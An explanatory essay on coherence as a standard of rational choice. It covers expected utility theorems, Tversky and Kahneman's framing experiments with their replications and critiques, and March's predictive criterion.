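# Coherence and Consistency as Standards of Rational Choice, and Utility-Based Arguments about Agents

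## Preferences, consistency rules and utility functions

Rational choice theory studies how agents choose, or ought to choose, given what they want and believe. Philosophers, economists and statisticians all work on it, and one branch, decision theory, deals mainly with choices whose results are uncertain. An agent is anything that can deliberate and act, usually a person but sometimes a group or, in recent work, an AI system. The standard theory puts very few limits on what an agent may want. She may care about money, her children or her stamp collection. The theory examines whether her preferences fit together. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) calls this a minimal account of rationality, because it sets aside whether the agent's desires are appropriate and her beliefs reasonable.

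A consistency requirement is a rule about how an agent's preferences must relate to one another, whatever they are preferences for. An agent is coherent if its preferences satisfy all the requirements being considered. The best-known result in the field is that an agent who satisfies four such requirements chooses as if maximising a numerical quantity, which economists call utility. The result is also used well outside economics. *Math for AI Safety* (Levine, 2026) presents it to mathematicians as one answer to why anyone should expect an agent, including an artificial one, to act like a utility maximiser.

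### Preferences and prospects

A preference is a comparison of two things from an agent's point of view. "Ann prefers tea to coffee" states a preference, whereas "Tea is better than coffee" leaves out the agent and "Ann likes tea" leaves out the comparison.

The usual starting point is weak preference, written X ≽ Y, which means that the agent finds X at least as preferable as Y. By definition, the agent strictly prefers X to Y, written X ≻ Y, when X ≽ Y but not Y ≽ X, and is indifferent between them, written X ∼ Y, when both X ≽ Y and Y ≽ X. "Prefers" on its own normally means strict preference.

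*Money-Pump Arguments* (Gustafsson 2022) defines the things an agent compares. A final outcome is a description of the world that captures everything the agent cares about. "Everything" is meant literally, so if Ann enjoys lemonade only in hot weather, "Ann drinks lemonade" is not yet a final outcome, but "Ann drinks lemonade on a hot day" may be. A prospect is a probability distribution over final outcomes, and a sure prospect has only one possible outcome. Many writers call prospects "lotteries", but they include ordinary options such as accepting a job or having an operation.

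Scholars have long disagreed about what it takes to have a preference. In 1938 the economist Paul Samuelson proposed defining preferences in terms of choices, without referring to mental states. On this view, which economists call revealed preference, Ann prefers tea to coffee if she takes tea when she could have had either. Most philosophers and decision theorists think instead that a preference is a judgment, and that the judgment explains the choice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) reports two arguments for their side. First, choices also depend on beliefs. A student picks a degree because of what she thinks it will lead to, so two students who want the same kind of life may enrol in different courses. Second, people have preferences among things they cannot choose between, such as winning one lottery prize rather than another. Defenders of the choice-based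 view reply that economics needs only the patterns in people's choices, not claims about mental processes. Guala, a philosopher of economics, rejects both positions and treats preferences as dispositions that depend on beliefs and may have many different underlying causes.

If preferences are just choices, an agent has a preference between any two options as soon as she has to take one of them, but if preferences are judgments, she may take one without having judged it better than, worse than or equal to the other. Those who hold that preferences are states of mind deny that machines have them, though they allow that a machine's behaviour may fit a ranking. Functionalists, who identify a preference by the causal role it plays in producing behaviour, have no such reason to deny that machines have preferences. The mathematics below is the same on all these views, since it concerns only the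 structure of the relation ≽.

### From a ranking to numbers

Suppose an agent is choosing between three holidays: the seaside (A), the mountains (B) and a week at home (C). She prefers A to B, B to C, and A to C. Each option's score is the number of options, including itself, that she does not prefer to it. A scores 3, B scores 2 and C scores 1, so she always prefers the option with the higher score. These scores are a utility function, which is an assignment of numbers to options that matches the agent's preferences.

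This recipe works for any finite list of options if her preferences are complete and transitive. Preferences are complete if, for any two options, at least one is at least as preferred as the other. They are transitive if X ≽ Z whenever X ≽ Y and Y ≽ Z. Suppose X ≽ Y. By transitivity, X is at least as preferred as every option that Y is at least as preferred as, so X's score is at least as high as Y's. Now suppose that X ≽ Y fails. Then Y ≽ X by completeness, so Y gets every point that X gets, plus one for itself that X does not get. Y therefore scores higher.

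Now suppose the agent prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. Each holiday is at least as preferable as itself and one other, so all three score 2. Equal scores represent indifference, but she is not indifferent between any of them. No other way of assigning scores would work, because any utility function would need u(A) > u(B), u(B) > u(C) and u(C) > u(A), which makes u(A) greater than itself. Incomplete preferences also rule out a utility function. Of any two numbers, either one is larger or they are equal, so numbers cannot represent a pair of options that the agent neither ranks nor finds equally good. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy states the general result that, on a finite set of options, a utility function exists if and only if the agent's preferences are complete and transitive.

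Such a function is ordinal, meaning that only the order of the numbers matters. The scores 100, 99 and −7 would do as well as 3, 2 and 1. Order is enough for choosing between certain outcomes, but choosing between gambles requires numbers that reflect more than order. An even chance of outcomes with utilities 2 and 4 averages 3, while an even chance of outcomes with utilities 0 and 5 averages 2.5, so the first gamble looks better. But an ordinal scale allows the 5 to be replaced with 10, since the order of the outcomes stays the same, and the second gamble then averages 5 and looks better.

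### The four axioms and the theorem

The philosopher Frank Ramsey saw in 1926 that the extra information could come from the agent's preferences over gambles, and the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern turned a similar idea into a theorem in 1944. The notation pX + (1−p)Z means the prospect that gives X with probability p and Z otherwise. The theorem needs four axioms, which apply to all prospects X, Y and Z.

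- Completeness: X ≽ Y or Y ≽ X. Any two prospects can be compared.
- Transitivity: if X ≽ Y and Y ≽ Z, then X ≽ Z.
- Independence: if X ≻ Y, then pX + (1−p)Z ≻ pY + (1−p)Z for every p above 0 and up to 1. Mixing both prospects in the same proportion with a third leaves the preference as it was.
- Continuity: if X ≻ Y ≻ Z, then there are probabilities p and q, strictly between 0 and 1, such that pX + (1−p)Z ≻ Y and Y ≻ qX + (1−q)Z. A good enough chance of the best prospect beats the middle one, and a poor enough chance does not.

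The case for independence is easiest to see with a coin toss. Suppose an agent prefers X to Y and must choose between two gambles. Both give her Z on tails, but one gives her X on heads and the other gives her Y. Since her choice makes no difference on tails, it seems that she should choose the gamble that gives her X on heads.

The continuity axiom seems less plausible when one of the outcomes is terrible. Many people would say they wouldn't accept any risk of death, however small, for $10. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that the same people would presumably cross a street to pick up a $10 bill they had dropped, which carries a very small risk of death. Their behaviour is therefore closer to the axiom than their stated view is.

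The expected utility of a prospect is the sum of the utilities of its outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. If prospect X gives outcomes o₁, o₂ and so on with probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, then

EU(X) = p₁u(o₁) + p₂u(o₂) + …

Suppose an agent has preferences over all the prospects that can be built from finitely many outcomes. By the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, her preferences satisfy the four axioms if and only if there is a function u, from outcomes to numbers, such that X ≽ Y exactly when EU(X) ≥ EU(Y). This function is unique except that any au + b, with a greater than 0, serves equally well. The theorem is a representation theorem, which is a proof that preferences obey certain axioms if and only if a certain kind of function can describe them. It also relies on the technical assumption that the agent treats a gamble whose prizes are further gambles as equivalent to the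 simple gamble with the same overall probabilities.

One half of the "if and only if" is easy. Anyone who ranks prospects by a weighted average satisfies the axioms, because numbers can always be compared, ranking by them never produces a cycle, and mixing the same third prospect into two others in the same proportion leaves their averages in the same order. The other half, that anyone who satisfies the axioms ranks prospects by expected utility, is more surprising. The proof compares each outcome with gambles between the best outcome and the worst. Continuity and independence guarantee a single probability of the best outcome at which the agent is indifferent between the gamble and having the outcome in question for sure. That probability is defined as the outcome's utility. The axioms together permit replacing each outcome in a prospect with its matching gamble, which reduces the prospect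 to one gamble between the best outcome and the worst. The chance of the best outcome in this gamble equals the expected utility of the original prospect. Since the agent prefers a higher chance of the best outcome, she ranks prospects by expected utility.

The holidays make this concrete. The agent still ranks A over B over C, and it now turns out that she is indifferent between the mountains for sure and a gamble with a 60% chance of the seaside and a 40% chance of staying at home. Set u(A) = 1 and u(C) = 0. Then

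u(B) = 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.6.

We can use these three numbers to rank prospects she has never considered. Let X be an 80% chance of the mountains and a 20% chance of home. Let Y be a 30% chance of the seaside, a 20% chance of the mountains and a 50% chance of home.

EU(X) = 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.48

EU(Y) = 0.3 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.42

If she obeys the axioms, she prefers X. Replacing the mountains with the equivalent gamble confirms this, since X then amounts to a 48% chance of the seaside and Y to a 42% chance. Another agent could rank the three holidays in the same order but be indifferent between the mountains and the gamble when it offers only a 20% chance of the seaside. Her u(B) is 0.2, so the expected utilities of X and Y are 0.16 and 0.34, and she prefers Y. Neither agent is mistaken, because the 60% and the 20% describe their preferences, and the theorem requires only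 that each figure be consistent with the rest of that agent's preferences.

### What the numbers mean

The numbers give the order of the outcomes and the ratios between differences in utility. For the first agent, the step from home up to the mountains is 0.6 and the step from the mountains up to the seaside is 0.4, so the upper step is two thirds of the lower. The zero point and the unit are arbitrary, as they are for temperature in Celsius or Fahrenheit. Multiplying every utility by 50 and adding 10 gives the holidays scores of 60, 40 and 10. The steps become 20 and 30, which are still in the ratio of two to three, and the expected utilities of X and Y become 34 and 31, in the same order as before. It makes no sense to say that the mountains are four times as good as home, because they score four times as much only on the new scale, and home scored zero on the old one.

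Comparisons between people fail for a related reason. Two agents may have the same preferences over every gamble on these holidays, and identical utility functions, even though one loves the seaside and the other finds it only the least bad option.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern's utility is built from preferences and is not an amount of pleasure. It is therefore circular to explain a preference by saying that its object has more utility. Nineteenth-century economists did use "utility" to mean something like pleasure, and they explained preferences by saying that people preferred whatever gave them more of it. Vilfredo Pareto objected that nobody had an accurate way to measure pleasure, and economists came to treat preference as basic. A utility function can also represent unselfish preferences, such as an agent's preference that strangers eat before she does.

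Finally, the agent need not calculate anything. The theorem establishes that her preferences match the ranking that some function u would produce, whatever process produces them. The ratios measure how much more she wants one outcome than another only if she values a gamble at the average desirability of its prizes. Someone who simply dislikes risk might demand a high chance of the seaside before giving up the mountains, and her u(B) would be high for that reason.

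### Deriving the probabilities as well

Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem applies to prospects whose probabilities are given, as in roulette. A climber deciding whether to try for a summit has to rely on her own judgment of the weather. In 1954 the statistician Leonard Savage proved a theorem for cases like hers. His agent has preferences over acts, each of which assigns an outcome to every possible state of the world. Going for a stroll without an umbrella, for example, yields a pleasant walk if it stays dry and a miserable one if it rains. Savage's six axioms include completeness, transitivity and the sure-thing principle, a close relative of independence that allows the agent to ignore any state in which two acts have the same outcome. If her preferences satisfy all six, there is a utility function for the outcomes and exactly one probability function for the states such that she ranks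 acts by expected utility. A simple case shows how preferences can reveal beliefs. Suppose someone is offered a prize if a coin lands heads, or the same prize if it lands tails. If she prefers to bet on heads, and the prize is worth as much to her either way, she presumably thinks heads more likely. The theorem requires a very large set of acts, some of them absurd, such as one that guarantees a miserable wet stroll even when it does not rain. There is also disagreement about whether the resulting probabilities and utilities are the agent's real beliefs and desires. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Decision Theory*, they need not be, but that is usually the best explanation of why her preferences fit the formula.

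### What the theorems leave open

Economists use the same theory to describe how people choose and to advise them how to choose. *Rationality, Preferences, and Utility Theory*, a textbook chapter, contrasts this with chemistry, which only describes how molecules behave. Because the theory has both uses, it is easy to read more into its theorems than they contain. A full defence of expected utility as a standard of rationality has to propose the axioms, argue that rationality requires them, and prove that agents who satisfy them maximise expected utility. Von Neumann, Morgenstern and Savage supplied the proofs. These show that no utility function fits an agent who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, but they don't give her a reason to change her preferences. Gustafsson therefore treats the four axioms as claims that still need an argument. For completeness, transitivity and independence, he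 argues that agents who break them can end up paying for things they could have kept for free. For continuity, he finds only an argument that comes close to this.

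## Why the wording of a choice should not matter, and how often it does

None of the four axioms mentions how anyone describes an option. A prospect consists of outcomes and their probabilities, so "a 90% chance of surviving" and "a 10% chance of dying" describe the same prospect. An agent who responds differently to the two phrases treats one prospect as two. Invariance requires that different descriptions of the same choice yield the same preference. Decision theorists mostly took it for granted and did not list it among their axioms. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman tested it and found that a change of wording could move half the people in a group from one option to the other.

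### Four rules in order of appeal

In *Rational Choice and the Framing of Decisions* (1986), Tversky and Kahneman identified four substantive rules behind expected utility theory and ranked them by normative appeal, meaning how hard it is to deny that a rational person should follow them. They left out completeness and continuity, which they treated as technical assumptions.

They put invariance at the top because all theorists accept it, including those who reject some of the other rules. If a person would agree on reflection that two descriptions present the same problem, she should choose the same way in both, even if she never stops to reflect. Changing the description without changing the outcomes gives her no reason to choose differently.

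The next principle is dominance, which requires an agent to choose one option over another if it is better in some possible state of the world and at least as good in every other. Tversky and Kahneman call this perhaps the most obvious principle of rational choice, and they regard both it and invariance as essential. They rank invariance higher but give no separate argument for doing so. One reason might be that comparing two options state by state already assumes that their descriptions don't matter.

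Transitivity, the third condition, holds whenever each option has a value that does not depend on what the agent compares it with. But if she cares about regret, how much she would regret taking a job may depend on which other job she turned down, so the job's value changes with the alternative. Some theorists have given up transitivity for this reason, and Tversky and Kahneman say only that it "could be questioned".

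The last principle, cancellation, is that an agent should ignore any state in which all her options have the same outcome. It underlies both the independence axiom and Savage's sure-thing principle. It seems reasonable to judge the options separately in each state because only one state will occur. Many theorists still rejected cancellation after the economists Maurice Allais and Daniel Ellsberg devised choices in which sensible people appear to violate it.

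The ranking was meant to challenge a common way of repairing the theory. When experiments showed violations of cancellation, some theorists dropped that rule and proposed a more permissive theory, which they hoped would both describe people's choices and set a standard for them. Others did the same with transitivity. This repair works only if a rational person could reject the rule being dropped.

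### The disease problem

The best-known evidence comes from *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1981). Students at Stanford University and the University of British Columbia answered short questionnaires in class. In one problem, they imagined that the United States was preparing for a disease expected to kill 600 people, and chose between two programmes for fighting it.

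A group of 152 students chose between two programmes. Under one, "200 people will be saved". The other offered a 1/3 probability that 600 people would be saved and a 2/3 probability that nobody would. Of these students, 72% chose the sure programme. Another 155 students read the same story, but with the sure programme described as one under which "400 people will die", and the gamble as a 1/3 probability that nobody would die and a 2/3 probability that 600 people would. Only 22% of this group chose the sure programme.

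If 200 of the 600 live, then 600 − 200 = 400 die, so the sure programme is the same in both versions. The gamble is also the same, since everyone lives with probability 1/3 and everyone dies with probability 2/3. On average it saves 1/3 × 600 = 200 people, as many as the sure programme, so it is reasonable to prefer either one. Switching from one to the other when only the wording changes violates invariance.

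Each student in this experiment saw only one version, so none of them contradicted themselves. But if the two groups were alike, about half of the students would have chosen differently had they read the other version. On other occasions Tversky and Kahneman gave both versions to the same people and discussed the results with them. Many still wanted the sure programme when the problem was described in terms of lives saved and the gamble when it was described in terms of deaths, although they also wanted their answers to be consistent. The effect persisted even after they understood it, as a visual illusion does.

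Wording affects doctors' choices too. In a study of lung cancer treatments by Tversky and medical researchers, 18% of respondents favoured radiation over surgery when the statistics gave survival rates, compared with 44% when they gave death rates. The effect was no smaller among experienced physicians than among clinic patients.

### Gambles that look better apart

In the disease problem, neither answer is wrong on its own. A different problem led most people to an answer that is. Tversky and Kahneman asked 150 students to make two choices, after looking at both:

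- A: a sure gain of $240, or B: a 25% chance to gain $1,000 and a 75% chance to gain nothing.
- C: a sure loss of $750, or D: a 75% chance to lose $1,000 and a 25% chance to lose nothing.

A was the choice of 84%, and D of 87%. The most common pair was A and D, which 73% chose, while only 3% chose B and C. Adding up each pair gives:

A and D: a 25% chance of 240 − 0 = $240, and a 75% chance of 240 − 1,000 = −$760.

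B and C: a 25% chance of 1,000 − 750 = $250, and a 75% chance of 0 − 750 = −$750.

B and C together leave the chooser $10 better off than the popular pair, whether she is lucky or not, so they dominate it. When 86 other students saw the pairs already added up, all of them chose B and C.

The dollars were imaginary, so Tversky and Kahneman ran a version with real payoffs. They divided the amounts by 50, told 126 new respondents that one in ten of them would play their chosen gambles, and added a third choice with only gains so that nobody would lose money overall. Of these respondents, 60% still chose the dominated pair and 6% chose the better pair. The experiment shows that the pattern also occurs with real money, but it was a weak test of whether incentives can remove it, because the mistake cost only 20 cents after the amounts were divided by 50.

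### A certainty that isn't one

The third demonstration bears directly on the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem's technical assumption about gambles whose prizes are other gambles. Tversky and Kahneman offered three groups a choice between winning $30 and a smaller chance of winning $45. One participant in ten played for real money.

| Game | Chance of $30 | Chance of $45 | Chose $30 |
|---|---|---|---|
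| One stage, high chances (N = 77) | 100% | 80% | 78% |
| Two stages (N = 85) | 100% on reaching stage two | 80% on reaching stage two | 74% |
| One stage, low chances (N = 81) | 25% | 20% | 42% |

In the two-stage game, players had a 75% chance of leaving at the first stage with nothing, and they had to choose before knowing whether they would reach the second. The "sure" $30 therefore had a probability of 0.25 × 1 = 0.25, and the $45 had a probability of 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.20, the same chances as in the last row. Even so, people chose much as they did in the first row, where the $30 was certain. Tversky and Kahneman called this violation of invariance the pseudocertainty effect.

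The difference between the first and last rows is the certainty effect, which Allais had discovered. It conflicts with expected utility theory for another reason. Set the utility of winning nothing at 0. Choosing the sure $30 then implies that u($30) > 0.8 × u($45). Dividing both sides by four gives 0.25 × u($30) > 0.20 × u($45), so the same person should also prefer a 25% chance of $30 to a 20% chance of $45. A person who switches to the $45 violates cancellation.

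A further 205 people answered all three questions without payment. Tversky and Kahneman give the number who chose each combination of answers, so we can count how many individuals were inconsistent. Just over half, 104, chose differently in the two-stage game and the equivalent one-stage game. Of these, 83 took the $30 in the two-stage game and the $45 in the one-stage game, and 21 did the reverse. Carelessness alone should have produced about as many switches in one direction as in the other.

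Tversky and Kahneman later found the same pattern among 72 physicians choosing between cancer treatments. In one version of the problem, there was a 25% chance that the tumour was treatable. If it was, one treatment guaranteed a normal life of 18 years and the other gave an 80% chance of 30 years. In this version, 68% of the physicians chose the guaranteed treatment. When the problem instead gave the overall chances, 25% for the 18 years and 20% for the 30 years, 32% chose the same treatment.

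Some of the 1981 problems test invariance less clearly because their two versions describe different events. Of 183 people who imagined losing a $10 bill on the way into a theatre, 88% would still pay $10 to see the play. Of 200 who imagined losing a $10 ticket, only 46% would buy another. Both groups were $10 poorer and faced the same decision about spending another $10. Similarly, 68% would travel 20 minutes to save $5 on a $15 calculator, but only 29% would for the same saving on a $125 calculator, although the total shopping bill was $140 in both cases.

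### How prospect theory explains the shifts

Tversky and Kahneman explained these results with prospect theory, which they had published in 1979 as a description of how people choose. It replaces the two ingredients of expected utility. A value function v replaces the utility of outcomes, and decision weights, written π(p), replace the probabilities. A prospect that gives x with probability p, y with probability q and otherwise no change has the overall value

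π(p)v(x) + π(q)v(y).

The function v applies to gains and losses from a reference point, whatever the person regards as neutral. Each extra dollar gained or lost matters less than the one before, and losses weigh more than gains of the same size. Tversky and Kahneman isolated the role of the reference point with another pair of problems. They told 126 people to imagine being $300 richer and offered them either $100 more for sure or an even chance of $200 more. Of these, 72% took the sure gain. They told 128 others to imagine being $500 richer and offered them a choice between losing $100 for sure and an even chance of losing $200. Only 36% took the sure loss. Both problems offer a choice between ending up $400 richer for sure and an even chance of being $300 or $500 richer.

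The disease problem works the same way. "Saved" suggests a reference point at which all 600 die, and "die" suggests one at which nobody does. Suppose, for illustration, that the value of saving n lives is the square root of n, and ignore the decision weights. Saving 200 for sure is then worth 14.1, while a 1/3 chance of saving 600 is worth 24.5 ÷ 3 = 8.2, so the sure programme scores higher. If the value of n deaths is minus the square root of n, 400 certain deaths score −20 and a 2/3 chance of 600 deaths scores −16.3, so the gamble scores higher. The same curve ranks A above B and D above C in the paired gambles.

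Decision weights account for the certainty effect. People give too much weight to small probabilities and too little to moderate and large ones, so a drop from 100% to 80% feels larger than a drop from 25% to 20%, even though each cuts the chance by a fifth. In the two-stage game, before weighing the options, players discard the first stage because it is the same for both, and then judge the $30 as if it were certain.

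Tversky and Kahneman describe two ways a chooser could avoid such effects, though people do neither reliably. She could convert every description into a standard form before judging it, as she would by adding up the paired gambles. Or she could value options in strict proportion to the money and the probabilities, so that how a problem was divided made no difference.

### Can one theory both describe and prescribe?

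In 1986 Tversky and Kahneman concluded that "no theory of choice can be both normatively adequate and descriptively accurate". They reasoned that a theory of how people should choose must require invariance, while a theory of how people do choose must allow for violations of it, because the violations are common and systematic.

Tversky and Kahneman argued that people follow the rules of rational choice when they can see that the rules apply. This was their answer to the objection that a rule most people break may not be a rule of rationality. They showed 88 people two lotteries that paid according to the colour of a marble. One lottery paid at least as much as the other for every colour, and more for two colours. All 88 people chose the better lottery. Tversky and Kahneman then merged colours with equal payoffs within each lottery, which hid the comparison. The better lottery now had a 7%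 chance of winning $45, a 1% chance of losing $10 and a 2% chance of losing $15. The worse one had a 6% chance of winning $45, a 1% chance of winning $30 and a 3% chance of losing $15. Of 124 people, 58% chose the worse lottery, which had two winning colours instead of one.

This is good evidence that people accept dominance but sometimes fail to notice that it applies. It is weaker evidence about the disease problem, where many respondents were still drawn to both answers after seeing both versions.

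### Replications of the disease problem

The second premise depends on the effects being real and common. The largest test of the disease problem, *Investigating variation in replicability* (Klein, Ratliff and colleagues, 2014), repeated it with 6,271 people in 36 samples from the United States and elsewhere. The effect, measured in Cohen's d, a standard scale on which 0 means no difference between the groups, was 1.13 in the original experiment and 0.60 in the replication (99% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.67). It was statistically significant in 86% of the samples, and its size was similar online and in the laboratory, and in the United States and abroad. The original figures therefore overstate the effect, but there is little doubt that it exists.

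Gaines (2025), in *Life-or-Death Framing of Public-Health Policy in a Pandemic*, tried the problem on people who had reason to take it seriously, asking 1,000 Americans in autumn 2020 how their state should relax its COVID restrictions. The gap between the two wordings was only about 5 percentage points and was not statistically significant. The gap was larger, about 20 points, among respondents who knew someone who had died of COVID, which counts against the idea that people resist framing when the subject is real to them, but there were too few of these respondents for a firm conclusion. Gaines also collected 11 estimates from other studies run in 2020. None was as large as the original, but most were at least as large as the 36-sample estimate. His own result looks like an outlier, perhaps partly because his wording, which spoke of saving "200 of those 600 people", made the arithmetic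 easier to see.

### Do the two wordings mean the same thing?

The first premise is more disputed. Invariance applies only to descriptions of the same choice, and several researchers have argued that the two versions of the disease problem give people different information.

David Mandel proposed that people read "200 people will be saved" as "at least 200" and "400 people will die" as "at least 400". On that reading, the sure programme is better in the first version, so it makes sense to choose it more often. When he added "exactly", 59% chose the sure programme when it was described in lives saved and 43% when it was described in deaths, compared with 58% and 26% under the original wording. But he had only about 38 people in each group, and the reduction in the framing effect was not statistically significant. Joe Simmons and Leif Nelson (2013), in *Exactly*, repeated the test with about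 98 people per group and found a strong framing effect even with "exactly" added. They also report that their colleague Uri Simonsohn uses "exactly" when he runs the problem in class, and that among 250 students over two years, 63% chose to save 200 for sure and 25% chose to let 400 die for sure.

A related complaint is that the sure programme is described incompletely. One version leaves out the 400 who die and the other leaves out the 200 who live, while both describe the gamble in full. DeKay and Dou (2024), in *Risky-Choice Framing Effects Result Partly From Mismatched Option Descriptions*, found that the choice of which outcomes to mention could enlarge, remove or reverse the framing effect. DeKay (2026), in *Risky-choice framing effects persist when option descriptions are matched and complete*, then repeated the study with 1,697 American adults, who each made four choices, about a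 disease, a drought, an investment and a wildfire.

With the standard descriptions, which give only half of the outcome, people chose the gamble 23.8% of the time in the gain version and 47.5% of the time in the loss version. When both versions gave both halves ("200 people are saved and 400 people are not saved", "200 people do not die and 400 people die"), people chose it 25.0% and 34.9% of the time. Complete descriptions thus reduced the gap from about 24 percentage points to about 10. Earlier studies had usually found no gap with complete descriptions, but DeKay notes that they typically had fewer than 100 participants in that condition.

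So some of the classic effect comes from what the descriptions leave out. This is also a problem for prospect theory, which does not specify how people interpret the missing half of a description or a phrase such as "400 people will not be saved". The model that best fitted DeKay's data assumed that people find "some not saved" less bad than "none saved". But a gap of 10 points between complete descriptions still violates invariance, unless the words "saved" and "die" themselves carry information.

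McKenzie, Sher and colleagues (2025), in *When and why framing effects are neither errors nor mistakes*, argue that it can be rational to respond to wording. Two logically equivalent statements can convey different information, because a listener also learns from the speaker's choice between them. A doctor who says that 85% of patients survive may be hinting that this is a good result, while one who says that 15% die may be hinting at a reason to worry. A patient who picks up the hint is reasoning well, and ignoring it could even be irrational. This account is plausible for the lung cancer statistics but less so for the disease problem, where readers are told to take the estimates as exact, though they may still sense which programme the writer favours.

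McKenzie and colleagues add that invariance presupposes complete preferences. A person who neither prefers one of the two programmes nor is exactly indifferent between them may choose one today and the other tomorrow without ever choosing an option she considers worse. They also do not accept that everyone endorses invariance on reflection. In recent studies, participants often saw nothing unreasonable in answering the two versions differently, and hearing arguments for and against the principle did little to change their views.

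These objections weaken the disease problem as proof of irrationality, but they matter much less for the paired gambles. There the numbers fully describe every option, and people have a preference between the totals, as the unanimous choice of B and C shows. The gambles and the marbles therefore support the 1986 conclusion better, because in both people end up with an option they would reject if they saw it plainly. Even these choices need not be foolish. Tversky and Kahneman allowed in 1981 that the effort of looking for other descriptions can justify acting on the first one available, and Kühberger (2023), in *A systematic review of risky-choice framing effects*, interprets framing effects as signs of adaptive mental processes rather than simply of irrationality.

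Adding up the paired gambles also shows which choices to give up, but nothing comparable settles the disease problem. Tversky and Kahneman compared the chooser to a traveller who notices that the relative heights of two mountains seem to change as she moves. She knows that some of her impressions must be wrong, and measuring the mountains could show which. No such measurement exists for preferences. If she favours the sure programme in one version of the problem and the gamble in the other, invariance requires her to give up one of these preferences but doesn't determine which. Tversky and Kahneman suggested asking which preference better predicts how she will feel about the outcome.

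## Coherence against the predictive criterion

Tversky and Kahneman ended their 1981 paper by arguing that coherence alone is not an adequate standard of rationality. They added a second standard, the predictive criterion, which requires a person's preferences to predict the satisfaction or displeasure that the outcomes will bring her.

"Predictive" here means predicting satisfaction, not behaviour. *Choices, Values, and Frames*, a lecture by Kahneman and Tversky published in 1984, mentions people who order a meal when they are ravenous and admit their mistake when the fifth course arrives. If a diner does this every week, her waiter can predict her order perfectly, but her preferences still fail the predictive criterion because she doesn't enjoy what she ordered.

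### The argument step by step

The 1981 argument against relying on coherence alone takes up only a paragraph. Its steps are:

1. Theorists of rational choice wanted to avoid the difficult problem of justifying values, so they made the coherence of preferences their only criterion of rationality.
2. This criterion requires people to remove inconsistencies but gives them no guidance on how to do it.
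3. The theory therefore assumes that a person who carefully asks herself "What do I really want?" will eventually arrive at coherent preferences.
4. Framing effects cast doubt on this assumption, because what a person wants can depend on how someone has described the problem to her.
5. It is therefore doubtful both that people can achieve coherence and that coherence is an adequate standard.

*The Framing of Decisions and the Rationality of Choice* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1980), an earlier version of the paper, explains why the first step is attractive. Consistency provides a practical test, since an observer can find a contradiction in someone's preferences without judging what is worth wanting. But the theory can never criticise coherent preferences, whatever they are. The everyday idea of rationality also expects a person to know her interests, act in a way that serves them, and keep her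 preferences fairly stable over time.

The second step is easy to check with the three holidays. An agent who prefers the seaside to the mountains, the mountains to home, and home to the seaside can remove the cycle by reversing any one of these preferences. Each reversal gives her a different ranking, and all three are equally coherent. A defender of the standard theory could reply that logic has the same limitation. If someone believes both that a shop opens on Sundays and that it doesn't, logic requires her to give up one of the beliefs but doesn't determine which. She can find out by going to the shop on a Sunday, however, and the complaint against coherence is that the theory provides no comparable way to decide which preference to reverse.

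Sometimes, as with the paired gambles, a person doesn't need one. Tversky and Kahneman think the theatre tickets may be another such case. When the same people answered both versions, those who first considered losing the cash became more willing to replace a lost ticket, but those who first considered losing the ticket did not become less willing to buy one after losing cash. Tversky and Kahneman infer that people could see the sense in treating a lost ticket as lost cash, but not in treating lost cash as a lost ticket. The disease problem and the two-stage game have no such asymmetry, so the second step of the argument applies to them in full.

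The fourth step is harder to establish. Tversky and Kahneman doubted that people reach coherent preferences when enough is at stake and tolerate inconsistency only when removing it would take more effort than it saved. They wrote that history and the study of political decisions offer little support for such optimism, but they gave no examples. Their better evidence is that people who had seen both versions of the disease problem often remained drawn to both answers.

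There may also be no existing preference for reflection to uncover. McKenzie, Sher and colleagues (2018) argue in *Constructed Preferences, Rationality, and Choice Architecture* that people must construct their preferences at least some of the time, and that this does not threaten rationality as long as they do it reasonably. If they are right, a person cannot always repair an inconsistency by working out what she already wanted.

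### March's second guess

Tversky and Kahneman credited the predictive criterion to James March, a scholar of how organisations make decisions. In *Bounded Rationality, Ambiguity, and the Engineering of Choice*, March (1978) described rational choice as involving two guesses, one about uncertain future consequences and one about uncertain future preferences. A woman considering a job in another city has to guess what the rent and the hours will be, and how much she will mind them once she lives there. Research on bounded rationality, which studies how people decide with limited information and limited ability to process it, had already changed how the theory treated the first guess, and March turned to the second.

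*Bounded Rationality, Ambiguity, and the Engineering of Choice* opens with a student asking March, after a lecture, whether the procedures of decision theory might make people's decisions worse, and what evidence there was that they made them better. March answered that the case for the procedures rested mainly on theorems, which hold if people specify the situation and apply the procedures correctly, and on the fact that clients pay for the advice. He conceded that the question was reasonable but that his answer may not have been.

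The predictive criterion is one way to test whether a decision was good. It also changes the question a person should ask herself from "What do I want now?" to "What will I feel then?" Tversky and Kahneman thought the second question, answered with care, could be the more useful guide in difficult decisions.

### Using feelings to choose a frame

The 1980 version of the paper applies the criterion to money. People normally think about a bet in terms of what they might gain or lose, while decision analysts advise them to think about their total wealth. The two habits can lead to different choices. Kahneman and Tversky report that most of a group of undergraduates refused to risk $10 on a coin toss unless they could win at least $30. Suppose that Ann, who has savings of $5,000, can bet on a coin that pays her $25 on heads and costs her $10 on tails. Suppose also that, when she thinks in gains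 and losses, each dollar lost counts three times as much as a dollar gained. She then values the bet at

0.5 × 25 − 0.5 × 3 × 10 = −2.5

and turns it down. If she thinks about her total wealth, she compares $5,000 for sure with an even chance of $5,025 or $4,990. The average is $5,007.50, and since such small changes hardly affect what she can afford, she takes the bet.

Under the predictive criterion, Ann should choose between the two frames by asking how she will feel after the toss. If losing $10 would actually upset her three times as much as winning $10 would please her, the gain-loss frame predicts her feelings better and she should refuse. If she will have forgotten the result by supper, the wealth frame predicts better and she should accept. Tversky and Kahneman point out that coherence and the predictive criterion can conflict here. The wealth frame helps to prevent inconsistencies,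 but the gain-loss frame may better predict a person's welfare.

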